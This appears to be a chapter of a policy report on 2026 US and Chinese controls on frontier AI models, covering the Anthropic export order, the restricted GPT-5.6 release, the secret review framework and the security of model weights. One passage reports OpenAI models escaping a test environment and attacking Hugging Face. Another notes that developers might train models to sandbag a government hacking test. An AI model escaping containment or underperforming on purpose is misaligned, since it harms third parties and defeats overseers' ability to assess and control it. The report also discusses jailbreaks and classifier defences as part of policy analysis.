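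Lutnick sent the order as an is-informed letter, in which the department privately tells one company that a named export needs a license. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters typically concern particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign national worldwide.

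That breadth fits badly with the regulation Lutnick cited, which deals with military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for requiring a license for everybody on that basis, whatever their country or purpose.

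The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Emailing a weights file to someone in Canada would be an export in the ordinary sense. It is much less clear that answering a Canadian's question is one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

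| Item controlled | Who would need a license | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly Anthropic's own foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who get those outputs | A ban on all use makes sense only if the safeguards fail to block them |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered software used remotely |

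Lutnick's order had the effect of the third option. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

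The Commerce Department could reply that heavy use of a model can amount to copying it through distillation, which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing in February. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

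The comparison may understate the problem, since the campaigns Anthropic reported were real. But copying a model this way takes an enormous number of questions. The risk of copying is therefore a reason to license or limit bulk use, but a poor reason to require a license for a Canadian lawyer who asks one question.

The theory about dangerous outputs is probably stronger. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that it didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

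Lawyers disagreed about the legal basis for the order as a whole. Rozenshtein thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic turned them off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality when people signed in. Its photo ID checks covered only some users.

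A check that satisfied the order would have required Anthropic to get proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each user before the first request, which is much harder than an ordinary ID check. A driver's license usually doesn't establish citizenship. A foreign passport does, but its holder may be a lawful permanent resident, whom the order didn't cover. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States and shut out Americans abroad.

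Small error rates would also have mattered. If 50 million foreign nationals had tried to sign in and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, it would have let in 50,000 people, and each admission could have been a violation. These numbers are hypothetical, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

Many users never sign in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the controls could apply to requests from other companies' apps, internal office tools and autonomous agents, and from a customer's foreign employees and contractors. Anthropic would have needed each business customer to check its users and block the foreign ones. An agent that works overnight complicates this, because someone would have to decide whose nationality counts.

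Checking Anthropic's own staff would have been easier, because US employers already verify whether each employee may work in the country. The company could have blocked foreign employees from the two models and any internal tool that used them. But many of its staff are foreign-born and needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

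In principle, Anthropic could have applied for licenses through BIS's online portal, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. That route is workable for a few dozen engineers but not for the general public.

### Partial return and withdrawal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, and the models were still offline a week later.

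On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex named more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic could easily check whether an organization was on the list, and no longer had to ask the nationality of each person there.

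Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique in the Amazon report and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary customers during routine programming.

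The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers found the original safeguards much better than the emergency order would suggest.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

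- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- How many kinds of attack it helps with
- How little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- How easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first point. With an agreed scale, the two sides would have had something specific to argue about on June 12.

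Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not say what would count as either.

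### Due process, reliance and speed

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Its complaint was therefore about how the government had used that power. Spencer Fane made the same criticism of the withdrawal letter, which offered no notice, hearing or appeal if the government reimposed the controls.

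At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export license applications, had not reviewed the order. He said the law didn't require them to. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies. Some critics also suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

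Customers had no part in these decisions. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and said the model was integral to its platform. Anthropic had sold the model for only three days before shutting it down, so Legion can't have relied on it for long. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit, which left the court little to overturn.

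A longer interruption to an established model would be more serious. Spencer Fane notes that contracts usually offer credits for short outages and a right to cancel after very long ones, and an 18-day outage falls between the two. Gartner, a technology research firm, said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

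Foreign governments worried about depending on a service that Washington could switch off. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said it was never a good idea to have only one option. French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" (Euronews, 2026). Christakis (2026) disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

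Americans also lost access on the first evening, which supports Christakis. The partial return of access on June 26 better supports the other side, because US institutions regained it first and allied governments didn't know when they would. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns that strict controls push buyers toward other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. He cites night-vision equipment and commercial satellites as earlier examples, but also thinks that weak controls let dangerous technology leak to rivals.

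The government's main defense was urgency. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem. When Lutnick eased the order, a Commerce spokesman pointed to how much the department had done in two weeks. Public rulemaking is slower, and the department apparently never finished its 2024 rule on cloud customers. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, months of public comment would have made no sense.

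Urgency is a good reason to act first and hold a hearing afterwards, but it doesn't explain why the department sent Anthropic no written evidence. The company could have fixed the flaw faster with an exact description of it. Urgency also doesn't explain why the department lifted the order without having published a standard for doing so.

### Approval before possession, an order after release

ATF approved silencer transfers one at a time, before the buyer took the item home, so an open background check on one buyer didn't delay the others. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and his letter cut off every user at once, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. The 2023 rule on braced pistols also applied to items people already had, but it gave owners about four months to register them, while Anthropic's customers had less than five hours before they lost access. The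 order could work after the release only because Anthropic still held the weights, whereas ATF had no way to disable silencers that shops had already sold.

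## GPT-5.6 and the White House list of trusted partners

On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations instead of the public. The White House had asked for the restriction before the launch, under a policy that President Trump had announced on June 2 and his officials were still working out.

### What Trump ordered on June 2

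*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed that day, deals mostly with protecting computer systems from hackers. One section covers the release of powerful AI models and gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a procedure.

The test measures how well a model can hack, and the government keeps it classified. If a model scores above a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, can designate it a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The procedure is a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

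- ask officials whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

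Under the order, the government's 30 days end when the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, who then have it to themselves for as long as the developer and officials choose. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners had the model for another two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the 30 days as early access before a broader release, which is easy to misread as meaning that the public gets the model when they end.

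Trump's order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the framework relies on incentives and doesn't make public release depend on government approval. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. The Commerce Department's export powers come from a statute, and the department used them against Anthropic ten days later. Another clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials kept off the partner list couldn't sue under the order.

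### Thirteen days of limited access

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met with the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it didn't expect the government to limit the launch to about 20 customers or approve each one. In a June 26 post quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the think tank Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning to open the model to everyone.

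GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol, the largest, as the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In one test of exploit writing, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "Cyber Critical" level in its safety policy.

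The restriction covered all three sizes. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which customers could already use, so restricting it probably provided less protection than restricting Sol. But OpenAI reported strong results for all three models in a second test of exploit writing, which may be why officials didn't treat them separately.

Accounts of how customers got access differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had started with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios reported that the government had approved them. Roytburg and Nolan reported that customers needed clearance, and that OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. These may all describe the same process, since if OpenAI dropped anyone the officials objected to, they had a veto even without signing an approval. None of the accounts mentions a company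 that officials turned down, so it is unclear how strict the review was.

Meanwhile the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that had tested the safeguards on Fable 5, also tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

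A White House official objected to that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 if the decision had been entirely its own.

### Gold Eagle and CNBC's report

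Trump's order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the order's deadline. White House (2026) describes a system in which government and industry report flaws, decide which are most urgent, coordinate checks and distribute patches.

Organizations that scan the same open-source code with the same model will often report the same flaw. In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Treasury Department launched Gold Eagle, a tool that spots duplicates and helps validate reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Gold Eagle mainly coordinates the work and doesn't direct companies to fix anything. When it launched, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day-to-day (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed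 Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*).

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also be used to control which partners get access to new models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz (2026) adds that, in CNBC's account, a central government body would decide which partners could join each new rollout. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

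The official's denial doesn't quite contradict the report, because CNBC's sources were talking about who gets early access and the official was talking about releases. The June order already gave officials a part in choosing trusted partners, so the dispute is over what happens when a company and the government disagree about a partner, which the order doesn't settle.

The link CNBC reported between approvals and Gold Eagle is less certain, because it relies on anonymous sources and the White House announcement covers only software flaws. Combining the two jobs would make some sense, since the organizations that can safely receive reports of unpatched flaws are probably mostly the same ones that can safely use a model to find them.

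Anthropic's terms later confirmed part of CNBC's report. By early December, the company was reviewing new applications for its top cybersecurity tier together with the US government, which gave the government a narrower role in approving customers than CNBC's sources had described. OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing Daybreak customers, but they don't cover the government's role.

### The unpublished framework

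Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went over it with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies that weren't invited would get no details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

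The outside world knows the framework mainly through people briefed on those meetings, who described it to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

| Subject | What the sources described |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Left out, with a statement that the framework doesn't restrict them after release |
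| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration rather than one office |
| Security during the 30 days | High-security storage, limits on which employees can use the model, and detailed access logs |
| When to submit | As close to public release as possible |

The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so developers can't tell for themselves whether a model is covered. Theresa Payton, a former White House technology chief, told the Daily Signal that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Developers can ask the government, but this is easier for OpenAI than for a start-up that officials haven't invited to a meeting.

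Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall these models after release, so an earlier review would be most useful for them. The gap may have practical causes, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would have little reason to hand them to the NSA. According to Mitchell, officials told industry executives at the August meeting that they might add open models later.

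The sources also couldn't tell Axios how officials would pick trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread confusion about the program and suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America."

On September 25, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the administration wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK institute, the British government's counterpart to the Commerce Department's testing center. If Britain has to wait for the US review, other governments probably will too.

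CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the commitment has little legal force. It centers on independent audits and the companies' internal controls rather than on who may become a customer.

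### Licensing by another name?

Several critics argue that the government now licenses AI models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing legal powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now often criticizes it, calls the system "informal" licensing with no consistent rules.

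The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that three steps in June together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step creates one. Trump announced a voluntary program on June 2, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market on June 12, and OpenAI agreed to a limited launch on June 26. The think tank sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

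OpenAI certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic. But it might have accepted a delay anyway, because it had been talking to officials since about late May and had expected some kind of staged release. The threat more plausibly explains why it accepted the strict version, which capped access at about 20 customers and gave the government a say over each one. Whether a program is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and the only recent example was Anthropic, which by the administration's account had refused to withdraw Fable 5.

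The think tank also worries about favoritism. It imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank doesn't claim that officials have used the list this way, but its concern about secrecy is fair because outsiders would have no way to notice such favoritism.

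Early access also gives the chosen customers a commercial advantage. Thirteen days with GPT-5.6 may not matter much to a bank, but the advantage would grow if every release worked this way. If a developer released a new flagship model every three months and trusted partners got each one a month early, those partners would have a better model than everyone else for a third of the year.

When officials previewed the framework, they largely left out smaller and open-source companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing what is in it. Many smaller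 developers will never make a covered frontier model and so lose little, but those catching up with OpenAI have to plan a launch without knowing whether the government will want a month with the model first.

The list could help smaller customers. Trump's order told officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic's first choices for Glasswing were mostly large companies, so officials could have used their influence to include smaller organizations. The list has not been published, so it is impossible to check whether they did.

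Some of Trump's allies object to the delay itself. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, wrote that the United States was departing "at our peril" from its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that, according to two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. If so, the limited launch made many American defenders wait for GPT-5.6 while keeping it from attackers who already had a comparable tool. Investors were more worried about unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build with "a moving target".

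### The case for a fast, flexible process

The framework didn't exist when GPT-5.6 was ready, so officials could allow the release without extra review, use emergency powers as they had against Anthropic, or ask OpenAI to begin with a limited release. Asking was the mildest way to get a review. The GPT-5.6 preview took no service away from anyone, unlike the Fable 5 order, which had cut off existing users. The delay was also well under the 30 days in Trump's order and far shorter than a public rulemaking. OpenAI called the arrangement the "strongest path to broader availability" but added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

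Flexibility is also useful because the field changes so quickly that a threshold written into law in June could be out of date by the fall. Some of the people who discussed the August meeting with Mitchell thought the guidance was thin because officials expected to revise the framework as the technology develops.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that developers might "game" a known benchmark to avoid regulation. A developer could train a model to do badly on those tasks without reducing its wider hacking ability. A detailed hacking test might also give attackers ideas. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might need to classify the test but told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

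Chilson's distinction seems right. Officials could publish how a company applies to be a trusted partner, what they look for and who decides, and still keep the hacking tasks classified. They could also revise those rules every month. Publishing the criteria wouldn't require naming any partners. Naming them might show thieves where to look, since the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview probably got in through a contractor, but Anthropic named Glasswing's launch partners itself.

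The strongest argument for some government role is that the models are doing real damage. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Choosing customers carefully wouldn't have stopped this, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests. The framework's rules on secure storage and access logs are more relevant, but they apply to the government's review period, not to a company's earlier work.

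Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It disagrees with defenders of the current process mainly about whether officials should have to explain their decisions.

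### A legal test and an unpublished one

ATF's test is set out in public statutes, and a refused applicant gets a reason and can contest it. The applicants whom examiners refused over their wording in early 2026 knew why, and ATF later approved them. The White House process could consider things that ATF's test leaves out, such as whether a company would keep a model safe or use it to protect the public. But a company missing from the GPT-5.6 preview couldn't know whether officials had objected to it or OpenAI had never proposed it. It had no published standard to cite, and because the White House maintained that it approved nobody, there was officially no decision to appeal.

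## Controls on the transfer of model weights

OpenAI could limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers because none of them received the weights. A company that hands over a copy of the weights has much less control over how it is used. In January 2025 the US government tried to require licenses for some of these transfers, and in October 2026 China proposed its own licenses.

### What counts as a transfer

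Developers copy weights for ordinary business reasons. A company may put a copy in a foreign data center so that customers there get faster answers, or give one to a cloud company that sells access to the model. It may sell a copy to a bank that wants to run the model in its own building, or post the file on a public site such as Hugging Face. These transfers leave the developer with very different amounts of control:

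| Copy goes to | Who can copy it again | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers abroad | The developer, and anyone who breaks in | Watch how people use the model, and delete the copy |
| A cloud company | The cloud company | Set terms by contract and ask for usage records |
| A buyer that runs the model itself | The buyer | Sue if the buyer breaks the contract |
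| The public | Anyone | Nothing about copies that people already have |

A foreign company can also get control of the weights without moving a file, by buying the developer.

The original stays behind after every transfer, and copying is quick. The size of the file is easy to estimate:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, common in data centers, could transfer it in about 27 minutes. The recipient could make another copy just as fast, and every copy would work as well as the first.

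Because the file is so large, a developer could slow its theft by limiting how fast each server sends out data. At 10 megabits per second, stealing the file through one server would take more than 18 days, while the server could still send customers about 300 page-length answers a second. The limit gives security staff time to notice a theft, but it does nothing once a copy has left.

### Marks, logs, encryption and secure chips

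A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the weights, with some numbers changed too little to affect the model's answers. If a copy turns up online, the developer can use this mark to work out whose it was. The mark identifies only the first recipient, though, because every copy made from that one carries the same mark. Fine-tuning the model or rounding its numbers to save space may also make the mark harder to read.

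Logs record who opened or copied the weights file on the developer's systems. They can expose an employee who downloads the weights without a good reason, but they can't record what happens on somebody else's computers.

A thief who steals an encrypted disk can't read the model weights on it without the key. But an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a buyer who runs it on ordinary machines can usually copy it.

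Secure chips are meant to keep the decrypted weights in memory that even the machine's owner can't read. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer's server requires signed proof that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The developer can require new proof every day and withdraw the model by refusing the next key, which restores much of the control it has over a hosted model. But a flaw in the chip, or a buyer with a good laboratory and plenty of time, could expose the weights, and one extracted copy would be enough to defeat the system.

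### The US rule of January 2025

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also put model weights under export control. A company would have needed a license to send the weights of a closed model to any country if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. That is about five times outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, and 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed would take about 116 days to perform that many operations.

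The rule had three main exceptions for weights:

- Open-weight models needed no license, however much computing went into them.
- Closed models needed no license if they were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model.
- Recipients with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries, such as Britain and Japan, could receive weights under a license exception.

The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so it would cover fewer models each time somebody published the weights of a stronger one. That was sensible, because licensing the export of a model does little good when a better one is free to download. But it also let foreign publishers decide how much the rule covered.

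Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement. Nobody had to apply for a license under the weights provision, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

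### What US law requires now

BIS's later rules have dealt with chips and data centers, and no general license requirement for weights appears to have followed. A US developer that sells unpublished weights to a French bank probably doesn't need permission. The older export rules still apply, however. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo, an exporter needs a license in cases such as these:

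- The recipient is on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted companies and people.
- The exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the item will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- The exporter knows that the item is for certain military uses.
- BIS has sent the exporter an is-informed letter, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

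These rules have a large gap because they generally don't cover software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, even though putting private data on the internet can count as an export. A US company could therefore need a license to send weights to a firm on the Entity List but not to publish the same weights for everyone, including that firm.

### China's draft of October 2026

China's catalogue sorts technologies into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a license for restricted ones, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. They can export everything else without a license but must register the contracts.

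On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, including 23 in AI. In an interview published by CCTV News (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the prohibited group would include AI-driven tools that write and alter malicious code. AI-assisted searching for software flaws would be restricted.

The thresholds for large models appear in an article by Rong Zhihui (2026), *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, published in Chinese. The core technology of a model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

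- Training took at least 10^26 operations, nearly the same line as in the abandoned US rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

A model would also be restricted if it was trained on what China classes as "important data", and prohibited if it was trained on "core data". Other tests apply to AI agents, such as whether an agent can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90% of the time.

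The ranking condition is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide whose ranking counts and a model can fall out of the top ten when competitors improve. But it adapts better than a fixed number, and it covers models that perform well with little computing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit but ranks in the top ten, according to Rong.

The ministry would treat a restricted model differently depending on how its owner offers it abroad:

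| How a company offers the model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | No license |
| As a light version on a user's own device | No license |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | License, which can be automatic |
| As a new open-source release | License, nearly automatic |
| On another company's servers abroad | Ordinary license |

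The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would face no real limit, although both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but it is closed, so the exemption doesn't apply to it.

The draft exempts hosted access because it restricts technology only when it moves out of China. That is easier to defend than Lutnick's order, which covered hosted use. But the exemption leaves foreign companies free to distill Chinese models, as Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing with Claude.

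### Registering while the list is a draft

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16, including deals that were already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

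The rule about foreign control is probably partly a response to the sale of Manus, an AI agent start-up that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. A rule that covered only files crossing the border might not have applied to such a sale.

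Registration seems to be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering both to release models openly and to license them for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said AI companies could carry on with their business "as usual". But two well-known companies finishing within six days is little evidence of how the ministry would treat a smaller firm or a more sensitive buyer.

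The ministry took comments until November 15 and does not appear to have published a final list by early December, so the registration duty continues.

Observers disagree about how far Beijing intends to restrict model exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That same month, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and secure, controllable AI in one speech. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) interprets this to mean that Beijing wanted both and hadn't decided how to balance them. The Straits Times' opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of models but isn't doing so now.

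The column's reading fits the draft best. A nearly automatic license won't keep a dangerous open model from the public. But it would require a developer to notify the ministry before putting the weights online, and officials could later make approval harder to get.

### Open-weight releases

Companies released several large open-weight models in late 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. The Chinese company Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot probably had to register before publishing the weights, since the earlier Kimi K3 exceeded the size limit.

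Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1 and promoted it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), from the newsletter The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Amazon probably didn't need permission under US export rules, because it made the weights public.

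No transfer rule can control the copies that people have already downloaded. A government can only punish someone who uses a copy to commit a crime, or order a website to take the file down. The developer could have delayed the release or tested the model for longer. It could also have changed what the model learned, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

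Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals. If the developer instead leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns that material and there is no refusal to remove.

To filter training data, a developer searches the text for certain subjects, usually with keywords or a smaller model that sorts documents, and deletes what it finds before training begins. Deciding what to delete is difficult. A guide to breaking into a server is an obvious candidate, but a bug report, a security textbook and the repaired code contain some of the same information.

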